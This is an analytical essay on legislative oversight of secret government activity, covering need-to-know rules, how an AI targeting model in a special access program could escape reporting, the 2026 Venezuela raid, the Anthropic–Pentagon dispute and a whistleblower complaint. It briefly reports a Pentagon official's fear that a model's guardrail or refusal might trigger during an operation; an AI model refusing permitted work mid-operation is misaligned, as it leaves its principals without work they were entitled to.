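The 9/11 Commission argued in its 2004 report that too much secrecy between agencies is dangerous. A need-to-know system assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The commission thought this assumption suited the Cold War better than the search for terrorists, where the person who can connect two facts may work in another agency. It also pointed out that officials risk punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

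Its main example was the search for two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew he had an American visa, but it did not get the two men onto a watchlist until late August 2001. When the FBI began looking for Mihdhar, a misunderstanding of the rules on sharing intelligence kept an experienced criminal investigator out of the search. No one can know whether earlier sharing would have stopped the attacks.

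The changes that followed also increased the risk of leaks. Chelsea Manning could copy diplomatic cables at a military base in Iraq partly because the government had made them more widely available after 2001. The commission's argument supports giving information to more people who can use it, which is different from opening a whole archive to everyone with a clearance.

The Pentagon now accepts part of this argument. Under its 2024 policy, officials are supposed to share special access capabilities promptly across the armed forces, since commanders can't plan to use a weapon they don't know about. The accompanying instruction also favors sharing with foreign governments "to the greatest extent practicable" where their forces complement American ones. Senior officials must normally approve such sharing, and allies may need to operate the equipment. Still, an allied officer could know more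 about a waived program than most of the American legislators who fund it.

### An AI system inside a compartment

Suppose the Pentagon wants to put a language model that helps choose targets into a special access program. If it creates a new program for the model, it must notify the defense committees and wait a month before starting. If the reporting duties still apply, the committees should also receive a short description, a cost estimate, a justification for the secrecy and a list of similar programs. They could then ask whether the model will recommend targets and who must approve them.

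Under the 2024 instruction, the department would more likely add the model to an existing program. The central office would notify the committees of the change, but the work could begin without a 30-day wait. The department could also put the model in a waived sub-compartment of an umbrella program that the whole committee can see. Most members would then know about the umbrella program but not that it contained the model.

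None of the Pentagon's reporting rules would routinely reveal how people use the system. Section 119 suits an aircraft, whose main risks show up as missed milestones and rising costs. A language model can become more dangerous with no change in its budget, for example if an analyst removes a contrary report from its files or an approving officer starts accepting its drafts after only a minute. Replacing one company's model with another's might not require notice either, though the two might produce different results from the same evidence.

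The intelligence agencies' twice-yearly briefings must describe a program's activity, but the description could be as general as "the system supported 4,000 analyses", and the law does not entitle the committees to the AI log behind it. For Pentagon programs, the best existing way to check what officials tell the committees may be through the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The 2024 instruction allows its staff into special access programs for specific projects if the department approves, so an auditor could in principle compare a sample of log entries with the officials' statements.

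President Trump's current policy on national security AI does little to inform Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered that within 90 days there be a new policy on governing such systems, with "reporting requirements" and a classified annex. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, but it does not mention notice to Congress. Officials who exempt certain contractors from its rules must report the exemption in writing within 30 days to two of the president's advisers.

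## The Venezuela raid of January 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his wife, Cilia Flores. They took the couple away by ship to face trial in New York. The Trump administration had told nobody in Congress that the raid was coming, not even the Gang of Eight. Two newspapers found out in advance anyway, and prosecutors say a soldier who helped plan the raid bet on its success.

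In February, unnamed sources said the military had used Anthropic's Claude during the operation. Anthropic had reportedly asked a contractor about that use, and the Pentagon later listed the question among its reasons for excluding the company.

### Who knew before the raid

Most of the evidence comes from prosecutors and journalists. Golden, Toropin and Schoenbaum (2026), in *Meet the 38-year-old special forces officer charged with using classified info*, give the government's account of the soldier's part in the planning. Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) covers the newspapers' decision to hold off on reporting and Trump's order. Michigan Public's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026) covers the notice to Congress.

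| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| December 8, 2025 | Master Sergeant Gannon Van Dyke joins the planning, according to prosecutors |
| December 30 to January 2 | Van Dyke allegedly bets that Maduro will soon lose power |
| January 2, shortly before the planned start | *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* know about the raid |
| January 2, 10:46 p.m. | Trump approves the raid |
| January 3, after the raid has begun | The White House briefs some congressional leaders |
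| January 3, early hours | Trump posts a photograph of Maduro in custody |

It is unclear whether the newspapers learned of the raid before or after Trump approved it. The timing of the calls to Congress is also unclear. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials called members "immediately after", according to Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune said he spoke to Rubio early that morning. It is not publicly known whether all eight leaders received a call that night.

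### Two reasons for telling nobody

Trump gave the simpler reason. "Congress has a tendency to leak," he told reporters that Saturday. "This would not be good."

Rubio's explanation had more to do with timing. In remarks quoted by Newsday, he said the raid was a "trigger-based mission" and "conditions had to be met night after night". He said officials could not call people to tell them it might happen sometime in the next 15 days. He added that the raid was "largely a law-enforcement function".

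Rubio's point about timing has some force, but only until Trump gave the order, since anyone told at the start would have had to keep quiet for two weeks. The first missiles fell a few hours after the order, and officials could have called the eight leaders in that time. A call that late would have left them no real chance to object, so his argument is stronger against consulting Congress than against notifying it. The bin Laden raid is also an awkward precedent for him, because the leaders heard about that target months before anyone had set a date.

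### How the legal label decides who hears

Rubio's remark about law enforcement matters because the rules on notice depend on what kind of operation the raid was.

If the raid had been a covert action, federal law would have let Trump tell only the Gang of Eight, or nobody, as long as he later explained why. But Jacobson (2026) pointed out in PolitiFact that it was not one, because the government never meant to hide its role. Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, told Jacobson that the raid "simply cannot fit" the definition. He said that almost every military operation has confidential parts, and that this does not make it covert.

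The main law on military action is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours afterwards. It doesn't specify how many members he must consult, or who decides whether consultation was possible. An administration could use Rubio's argument about timing here.

The administration called the raid a law enforcement operation with military help. Federal agents don't tell Congress before they arrest somebody, so on this view the administration didn't have to give advance notice of the raid. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, at first questioned the raid's constitutional basis. After Rubio told him that the strikes had protected the people carrying out an arrest warrant, Lee wrote that the action probably fell within the president's inherent authority. Democrats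 rejected the administration's argument. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, called the raid an unauthorized use of military force, and Senator Tim Kaine called the strikes "clearly illegal".

The Justice Department had indicted Maduro in 2020, so the warrant was real. But the whole operation is hard to describe as an arrest. Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died, and Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time. The covert action statute would have required the clearest explanation, even though it exists to protect secrecy.

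Past practice is a weaker guide than either side suggested. Jacobson calls it unusual for an administration not to tell at least the eight leaders in advance, but the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2023 that advance notice is not typical for sensitive military operations. They may have meant different kinds of operations, since special forces carry out many small missions and rarely capture a head of state. Courts have offered little guidance. Sarah Burns, a political scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Jacobson that Congress would have to pass laws that created greater consequences for a president who ignored the rules.

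### The newspapers and the bets

Semafor, citing two people familiar with the newspapers' talks with the administration, reported that both papers held back for several hours after officials warned that a story could expose the troops. Nobody has explained publicly how the papers found out. An official may have leaked the plan, or somebody may have told reporters on purpose to manage the coverage. Either way, journalists at both papers knew about the raid before the leaders of Congress did. The total secrecy that administration officials praised the next day had depended partly on reporters keeping quiet.

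The other disclosure involved bets on Polymarket, an online prediction market where users buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Van Dyke, a special forces soldier based at Fort Bragg, had signed agreements not to reveal anything about the operation. According to the government, he moved $35,000 into a cryptocurrency account on December 26. ABC Audio's *Tentative trial date set for soldier who allegedly made $400,000* (2026) reports that he then placed 13 bets. They totaled about $33,000, most of it placed on the night of January 2. He allegedly made more than $404,000 on Maduro's fall and over $5,000 on three other contracts about Venezuela.

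By those figures, he paid about seven cents for each dollar he stood to collect, so other traders thought Maduro's removal that month very unlikely. A burst of buying on a public website could have alerted anyone watching the market, including Venezuelan intelligence, though no public evidence suggests that it did. The bets did not attract wide attention until days after the raid, and they revealed no details of the plan. But Michael Selig, chairman of the federal agency that regulates prediction markets, said Van Dyke had put the lives of American troops at risk.

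Van Dyke pleaded not guilty on April 28 (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel*). His lawyers have mostly challenged the charges rather than the government's account of events. At a hearing on October 7, they argued that the bets were gambling and so not covered by commodities trading law, and that the alleged fraud had no victim. Judge Margaret Garnett seemed skeptical, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026). She said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information, and the bet was "just part of it".

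The trial was due to begin on December 7, 2026. Six days earlier, the defense was still arguing that prosecutors could not show any link between the alleged crimes and New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). The case may force the government to reveal more about the raid. Another defense lawyer, Mark Geragos, said in June that prosecutors would have to prove who was in the White House Situation Room and who made the decision.

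### Whether telling the eight would have endangered the raid

The administration can fairly say that leaks by other people don't show Congress would have kept the secret. If a soldier and some unknown source had already put the mission at risk, telling eight more people would have added to the danger. A leak was also unusually dangerous because the troops were flying into a defended capital. Some Democratic leaders might have wanted to stop a raid they thought illegal, which would have given them a motive to leak that most soldiers lacked.

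The added risk was probably small, though. If each of the eight leaders had the illustrative 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year, telling them 15 days ahead would have created about a 0.2 percent chance of a leak. If they were ten times as likely to leak, the chance would have been 1.7 percent. The real chance could have been higher because the operation was so close, but calling them on the night of the raid would have reduced it to almost nothing.

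Trump gave no example of a congressional leader who had revealed a coming operation. He complained about Congress as a whole, although he could have told only the Gang of Eight. Keeping Congress uninformed also didn't keep the secret inside the government. The raid surprised Maduro because the people outside government who knew about it did not publish, and because nobody in Caracas seems to have acted on the bets.

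A fear of leaks is hard to distinguish from a wish to avoid objections. A bipartisan group of senators was already trying to bar military action in Venezuela without Congress's approval, although the Senate had rejected a similar resolution. Congressional leaders who heard about the raid in advance might have kept the secret and still told the president not to go ahead.

### What is known about Claude's role

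The reports about Claude appeared about six weeks after the raid. Two sources with knowledge of the matter told Axios that the military had used the model during the operation itself as well as in preparing for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). According to Scientific American, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios could not confirm the Palantir connection.

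Axios also could not establish what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence, and at the time it was the only such model available on classified networks. That night it might have done routine office work, such as summarizing intercepted messages, or it might have helped locate Maduro, which could have influenced who lived and died. Anthropic declined to comment on whether Claude had been used in any operation.

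An AI log would probably settle the matter, but few people outside the military could have seen one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over its exclusion, found that the company could not view the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic also could not see the risk score that the government version of Claude gave each prompt. Nothing public indicates that the officials who called congressional leaders after the raid mentioned AI.

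### How a question to a contractor became a dispute

On classified networks, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also had no access to the prompts, so it couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to those limits and could only ask.

Accounts conflict on what Anthropic asked. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, in a way that suggested the company might not approve. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon and said its talks with Palantir and other partners covered only routine technical matters. Fortune (2026) reported that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval.

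Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said in a podcast interview that the question alarmed him because he wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He took the worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the department's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier. The worry was sensible, whatever Anthropic had meant.

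In a March 2 memo, Michael listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The district court found the evidence weak. The record did not show whether the executive who asked was worried about the law, morality or whether Claude could do the job. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department before it acted that the company did not object to the use.

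The federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the exclusion under a different law, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the opinion recounts Michael's view that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. The majority accepted that the company could change Claude's behavior with each new version. On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

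Answering Anthropic's question would have revealed secret information to more people. The company had a top secret facility clearance, gained after 18 months of vetting, but that did not give it a need to know. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If so, company executives could have learned of some operations before anyone in Congress did. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

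There are good reasons not to have a private company oversee military operations. Voters can't remove its executives, and it has a commercial interest in what it finds. But if the company may not ask how the military uses its model, somebody else outside the chain of command has to ask. Congress was not well placed to do that. When Hegseth excluded Anthropic, the law required him to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. According to the district court, he sent six identical letters that did not discuss this.

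### Notice before the attacks on Iran

The same administration has notified congressional leaders differently from one operation to the next. Before bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it told Republicans but not Democrats, according to Jacobson. The White House disputed such accounts at the time, saying it had called Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, before the strike and could not reach Jeffries until afterwards.

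If Jacobson's account is right, the notice had little value as oversight. The Gang of Eight includes both parties so that at least some members have a reason to ask hard questions. Leaving out the president's opponents removes those members while still sharing the secret with politicians who might leak it. Security concerns would justify this only if Democrats leaked more than Republicans, and no public evidence shows that. The White House's complaint about a leaked damage assessment came after the bombing, so it can't explain a decision made before the bombing.

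By early March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. This time Rubio alerted the Gang of Eight before the attack, the Washington Examiner reported. That undercuts the broadest version of Trump's argument, since an administration that thought these leaders could not keep a secret probably would not have told them about an attack in advance. Rubio's narrower argument still holds, because it is easier to give notice of an attack with a fixed date than of a raid whose date depends on conditions.

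Leaders who get advance notice of an attack don't necessarily learn how the military will choose its targets. Ma reported in March that the military was still using Claude in the war and that AI was helping it identify potential targets quickly. It is not publicly known whether Rubio mentioned this to the eight.

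## The whistleblower complaint against the Director of National Intelligence

Intelligence employees can report wrongdoing to Congress, so its overseers don't depend entirely on what officials choose to tell them. In the spring of 2025, one employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, who then coordinated the country's 18 intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. The complaint alleged that Gabbard had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons. It stayed in a safe until February 2026, while the inspector general waited for Gabbard's office to decide how it could be sent to Congress.

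The restricted report described a phone call, intercepted by the NSA, in which two foreign nationals discussed someone close to President Trump. Analysts could not tell whether the conversation was gossip or deliberate misinformation, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. Andrew Bakaj, the employee's lawyer, says Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and told the NSA to send the details only to Gabbard herself. The employee also alleged that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, again for political reasons. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*, Gabbard's spokesperson said she had acted within her legal authority throughout.

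### The legal route to the committees

An intelligence employee who wants to take a serious problem to Congress can start with the inspector general of the intelligence community, whose office is part of the director's organization but is supposed to work independently. The problem must be an "urgent concern", which roughly means a serious abuse, breach of law or failure in an intelligence activity, rather than a disagreement about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint meets that definition and appears credible. If so, the inspector general sends it to the director, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

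If the inspector general does not find an urgent complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees. The employee must first tell the inspector general and then follow the director's instructions for contacting the committees securely. A chart in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows no deadline for those instructions. The complaint against Gabbard took this route, so the law left Gabbard, as director, to issue the instructions.

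Most of the dates below come from the employee's lawyers, in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). The lawyers are an interested party, but they rely largely on letters from the inspector general.

| Step | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Employee files the complaint | None | One page in mid-April 2025; classified evidence added by May 21 |
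| Inspector general decides | 14 days | Decided on June 4 |
| Employee asks to contact the committees | None | June 6 |
| Director gives security instructions | None | Approved delivery to the Gang of Eight on January 30, 2026; had given the employee no instructions by February 24 |
| Employee takes the complaint to the committees | None | No public sign that this happened |

### What the inspectors general thought of the complaint

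Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they were credible. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, she concluded that the allegation about the restricted report did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the allegation about the unreported crime. The lawyers say nobody told their client about the June 9 finding until February.

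Christopher Fox, who took over in October, agreed with Johnson about the first allegation. He wrote that the employee "could not have reasonably known the intent" behind the restriction and had offered only speculation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. He added that there are many legitimate reasons to limit who sees a sensitive report. The objection is serious because restricting access to an unverified rumor about the president's circle could be ordinary caution. But it would also defeat most complaints about motive, because employees rarely have proof of what a superior was thinking. An investigation might have found such proof. Fox said the office had closed the complaint in June 2025 and taken no further investigative steps, so it seems nobody independent ever tested the second allegation.

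Fox also wrote, according to the Associated Press (2026), that he would probably not have found the complaint urgent, in which case it would never have gone to Congress. He still respected Johnson's decision and pressed for delivery. Fox had been a senior adviser to Gabbard, according to his official biography from her office, ODNI. That gives critics a reason to discount his opinion, though Johnson, a career official, had reached the same view of the first allegation. The lawyers point out that Gabbard had also placed one of her advisers in Johnson's office on May 9, while the complaint was pending. Nothing public shows that the adviser influenced the decision.

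### Eight months without instructions

Johnson's counsel asked Gabbard's acting general counsel for the security instructions on June 6. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office repeated the request at least monthly. At a meeting on December 4, Fox raised the request with Gabbard, who said her former acting general counsel had never told her about it. She approved delivery on January 30, 238 days after the first request and 57 days after the meeting.

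Fox attributed the delay to complex classification questions, personnel changes and the 43-day government shutdown that began in October. The shutdown explains little of the delay, because the request had already been waiting for almost four months when it began. Gabbard wrote that she had known about the complaint in June but thought the matter was over, and that she took "immediate action" when she learned otherwise in December, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Another eight weeks passed, which is hard to reconcile with that description, although officials may have spent some of that time on redactions.

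Gabbard said it was "a blatant lie" that she had hidden the complaint in a safe, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She said that she had never possessed the complaint and that security rules required the inspector general to lock it up. That seems correct, but the complaint could not leave the safe until her office acted.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused Gabbard of trying to bury the complaint and said she had missed a 21-day deadline. Gabbard answered that the deadline covers only complaints found both urgent and credible, and the statute supports her. The statute also required her to give the employee instructions, but her general counsel, Jack Dever, said it sets no timeline for doing so. The employee's lawyers accepted that he might be "technically correct" but said no reasonable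 person would think the time was unlimited.

If Gabbard's account is true, one lawyer's failure to pass on a message could have caused most of the delay, without any plan to hide the complaint. The whistleblower's lawyers believe she deliberately obstructed their client. For months, outsiders would have been unable to tell which explanation was correct.

The committees' members learned of the complaint only when Bakaj sent them a letter in November, according to Newser's *After 8 Months, Complaint About Gabbard Still Sits in Safe*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. They could not have pressed for the complaint before then. Warner's account of six months of negotiation with Gabbard is hard to reconcile with this timeline, because the eight lawmakers began reading the complaint about ten weeks after the letter.

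### What the eight could read

Fox's staff began showing the complaint to members of the Gang of Eight on February 2. They carried it by hand, allowed no notes, and took it back after members read it. Some congressional staff also read it, according to the Associated Press.

The law on these complaints names the intelligence committees as recipients and does not mention the Gang of Eight. Dever said that delivering the complaint to the eight had satisfied the duty to notify Congress. The employee's lawyers disagreed, because their client has a separate right to take the complaint to the committees.

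The copies were also heavily redacted, so Warner said he could not judge the complaint's credibility. The committees' Republican chairs, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, read a redacted version and agreed with the inspectors general that the complaint was not credible. Neither party's leaders could check their views against the intelligence report itself.

Members of the eight asked for that report. Gabbard's office answered that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. On February 24 Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, protested in a letter to her, which appears in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). They called such a claim over an intelligence report unprecedented.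 They asked whether Trump had made it himself and, if so, when and on what basis, or who had made it if he had not. They also asked Gabbard to give the employee the missing instructions.

A fear of leaks does not explain the refusal well. Fox had told Congress that the agency behind the report would ordinarily limit such intelligence to spoken briefings for the Gang of Eight, so the people refused would normally have heard it. If the report became part of the president's deliberations once Gabbard took it to Wiles, as the administration could argue, then a president could keep any intelligence report from Congress by having someone take a copy to the White House.

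### What the newspapers had already printed

*The Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence on February 2, while most of the eight were still waiting to read it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* credits press coverage with forcing the delivery. Gabbard had approved the delivery three days before the first article, though reporters' questions may have reached her office by then.

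Within a week, newspapers were reporting that the intercepted call partly concerned Iran. Later reports claimed that the person discussed was Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. Warner and Himes wrote that they could not confirm this, even though they were among the few people allowed to read the complaint.

Bakaj and a senior intelligence official were the two people who confirmed the intercept to CBS News. The details came out after members of Congress had seen the document, but that timing alone does not show that Congress was the source. The eight are also unlikely to have supplied Kushner's name if the redactions hid it from them.

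### How the dispute ended

The dispute seems to have faded without a public resolution. Bakaj and his colleagues threatened to sue if the instructions did not arrive by February 13, but the instructions still had not arrived when Warner and Himes wrote. Gabbard does not appear to have answered Warner and Himes publicly, and the privilege claim remains unexplained. She left office on June 18, according to *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (Bolt, 2026).

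Six days later Fox testified at a closed hearing of the House committee. He did not discuss the Gabbard complaint in his written testimony but described wider problems with the process. His office had received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years, and *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026) reported "systemic delays" in how the office had handled them.

### The security case for tight handling

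The complaint warranted careful handling because a leak could have warned foreign officials that the NSA was listening to their calls. Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent-concern complaint. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had required hand delivery.

Bakaj had offered to give the committees an unclassified briefing. Dever warned him that he or his client might break the law by inadvertently revealing secrets, according to the radio station WIND. Bakaj was eligible for top secret information and had asked for access to this matter, as he wrote in Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026).

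These arguments justify keeping the complaint in a safe and limiting who could read it better than they justify the delay. If each of the eight had the illustrative 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year, showing them the complaint in June would have added about a 2.6 percent chance of a leak by the end of January.

A less sensitive version of the complaint might also have reached the committees sooner. Gabbard objected that the employee had included secret intelligence when a reference to it would have been enough. The employee's lawyers say the original page left out the most tightly held material, and that investigators then asked for it. If they are right, Gabbard's office could have cleared that page for the committees in June while keeping the evidence in the safe.

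### An independent custodian or a fixed deadline

The inspector general already held the complaint, so a different custodian would have helped only if it also had the power to decide how the complaint reached Congress. The law could give the inspector general that power whenever a complaint concerns the director. Gabbard would then have had no control over the timing, whether or not the allegation was true.

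Even an independent custodian needs evidence that other people hold. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's 2026 report says the office must often get records through units whose leaders may be the subjects of its reviews. An inspector general seeking an agency's AI logs could face the same obstacle. In a separate case in January 2026, Fox asked another inspector general's office whether it was reviewing a matter he was examining. The office replied that it knew of no relevant documents, although its review had begun eight days earlier. When the 14 days ran out, Fox was not confident that he had the evidence he needed.

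A simpler change would have been to set a deadline for the director's instructions. Under the seven-day limit that applies to forwarding credible complaints, Gabbard's instructions would have been due on June 13, 2025. But in 2019 an acting director missed that limit with a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, because he decided it was not an urgent concern. A week after the deadline, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) told the House committee what had happened, and the complaint reached Congress about three weeks late. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

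In 2019 the inspector general could report a missed deadline. In 2025 no statutory date had passed, and the monthly reminders went to the same office that was causing the delay. A deadline may, however, lead hurried officials to black out more than they need to. Congress could reduce the incentive to stall by having the inspector general apply the agency's standing rules for that kind of intelligence if the director gives no instructions in time. Under that rule, the Gang of Eight would have received a spoken briefing in the summer of 2025.

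## Small parliamentary committees in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch and British parliaments each leave most oversight of secret intelligence work to one small committee. Unlike the Gang of Eight, both committees meet regularly, see secret papers and have their own staff, so they show what a small group can do with more than an occasional briefing. The Dutch committee has had a leak, which the police and then parliament investigated.

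### A Dutch committee of party leaders

The Dutch committee, the CIVD, belongs to the Tweede Kamer, the country's House of Representatives. The press calls it the "commissie-stiekem", roughly "the sneaky committee". It oversees the secret work of the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and the military one (MIVD). Party leaders have held almost all its seats since 1952, at first only by custom, according to a Tweede Kamer paper from the 1990s.

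The number of party leaders on the committee has changed several times. In a Tweede Kamer debate in the 2002–2003 session, a Socialist member objected that only the three largest parties had seats. By 2015 the leaders of all the parties were members, according to the CIVD's *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten over haar werkzaamheden* (2016). The House has since cut the committee to the leaders of the five largest parties, who may add two more.

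Reducing the committee from 12 leaders to five would lower the yearly chance of a leak from 5.8 to 2.5 percent, at the illustrative rate of 0.5 percent per person. But a committee of five also excludes the smaller opposition parties. In the second half of 2024, three of the five members, including the chair, Geert Wilders, led parties in the governing coalition. The Gang of Eight, by contrast, always has four members from each party.

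The CIVD's *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten over haar werkzaamheden* (2025) shows that the committee sees much more than a Gang of Eight member does. It met 35 times in 2024, with average attendance of 79 percent. Three ministers and the heads of the services attend its regular meetings and answer questions about secret budgets, annual plans and current investigations. The committee has eight support staff.

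Some of this work looks useful. The committee complained that it could not tell what the AIVD's budget paid for, and it asked why the service had not warned the victims of a Chinese hack. In November 2024 it discussed problems with the two services' internal logging and with access rights to bulk datasets, which is similar to overseeing AI logs. The public report does not describe the problems, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee's questions led to a solution.

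### What the newspapers revealed in 2014

The Dutch leak grew out of an argument about what ministers had told parliament. In October 2013 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the NSA had collected data on 1.8 million Dutch phone calls. Ronald Plasterk, the interior minister, said on television that the Dutch services were not involved. A month later the services told him that the Dutch had gathered the data themselves. The data were metadata, which are records of calls without their content. The government did not publicly correct Plasterk's account until February 4, 2014.

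The dispute was over whether ministers had already told the committee in secret, at a meeting on December 12. The government asked for permission to say publicly that they had, and the committee refused because its discussions are secret. Opposition leaders then proposed a motion of no confidence in Plasterk for failing to inform parliament. The motion failed, but Plasterk could not describe the December meeting in his defense.

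On February 18 the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* described the meeting anyway, reporting that the defense minister and one of her officials had told the committee that the Dutch services had collected the data and shared it with the NSA. Opposition sources said they had not realized the remark was politically important. The next day, three insiders told *de Volkskrant* that the head of the MIVD had mentioned the matter only in passing. The committee came close to breaking the rule it was trying to enforce when it gave reporters a statement saying that, in light of Plasterk's public remarks, it did not consider itself informed.

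### What the inquiry could and could not establish

The committee filed a criminal complaint on March 13, 2014. Detectives checked the phone records of the party leaders and the committee's clerk for the *NRC* journalist's number. The records showed when calls took place and how long they lasted, but not what anyone said.

The investigation stalled in November 2014. The constitution sets a special procedure for prosecuting members of parliament for offenses in office, and prosecutors spent a year deciding whether they still had jurisdiction. They handed the case to parliament in November 2015, 20 months after the complaint.

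Under an 1855 law, a committee of seven members led by Carola Schouten then had three months to investigate. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag Commissie van onderzoek* (2016), calls the procedure a "mission impossible", a phrase used by a 2010 inquiry into another leak. The committee could not give orders to the police. It could question witnesses under oath, but prosecutors could not use that testimony in court. It also had to keep the records of its informal interviews secret, so even a confession would have been of little use.

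The committee interviewed 19 people, including Plasterk and all the party leaders who had belonged to the CIVD at the time. Nobody confessed or accused anyone else. Many had talked to the *NRC* journalist during those weeks, but all said they had never discussed the CIVD's meetings with reporters. After two years, none could remember exactly what they had said in the calls. The journalist refused to name his sources.

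The inquiry established that someone had broken the secrecy rule, because the article contained details known only to people who had attended the meetings or read the minutes, but it could not identify the source. Ministers and officials had also attended, and the clerk was the only official the inquiry questioned. It did not question the leaders' aides or press officers. The source may therefore not have been a party leader.

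The Tweede Kamer's *Commissie van onderzoek* (2016) also concluded that the CIVD had no "culture of leaking", but this finding is weaker because it rests largely on what the members said about themselves. In the debate on the report, one member of parliament said the CIVD had leaked much more often. The inquiry had heard of one earlier breach, which the CIVD settled internally. At the illustrative rate, 12 leaders would leak about once in 17 years, so two breaches within a few years would suggest a higher rate if leaders were responsible for both.

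The published details revealed no operational information, but they showed whether a minister and his opponents were telling the truth, which gave both sides a motive to leak. Party leaders may therefore leak an embarrassing conversation within weeks even if they would keep an informant's name secret for decades. An AI log can contain both kinds of secret, but the Dutch case shows a risk of leaks only for politically embarrassing ones.

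### Tighter rules on secrecy

The committee has tightened its handling of papers over the years. Members once received papers in advance, but now read them under supervision or at the meeting, and the papers then go back into a safe. After the inquiry, Houwers proposed in *Motie van het lid Houwers* (2016) that members share nothing from the committee with their aides or press officers.

In April 2024 the committee confirmed that members may not reveal what ministers told them or what ministers left out. The rule covers omissions because a series of denials would eventually reveal the secret. But it also means that no member may publicly contradict a minister who falsely claims to have informed the committee.

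The Dutch committee at least keeps minutes. According to *NRC*, committee members used them in February 2014 to reconstruct what they had heard the previous December. The Americans briefed on interrogation after 2001 had no such record.

### The Dutch expert review body

Party leaders have little time to read intelligence files, and the Dutch system does not depend on them to do so. A separate expert body, the CTIVD, describes its task as independently investigating whether the services act lawfully. The politicians handle policy, priorities and money. The CTIVD said in its *Jaarverslag 2012* that the services had cooperated fully.

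The metadata affair shows how the two can work together. The House passed a motion on how the services share data they have not yet evaluated. The experts then investigated how the services were carrying it out and published their findings in May 2016 in the CTIVD's *Toezichtsrapport over de uitwisseling van ongeëvalueerde gegevens*. The public learned more about the practice from the experts than from the leaders' argument over the December meeting.

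Some CTIVD reports have secret annexes, which the CIVD discusses in two steps. It first questions the experts without ministers or the services present, so the experts can speak more freely, and later questions the ministers without the experts. Members can then compare the two accounts, which a congressional leader who hears only from the agency can't do.

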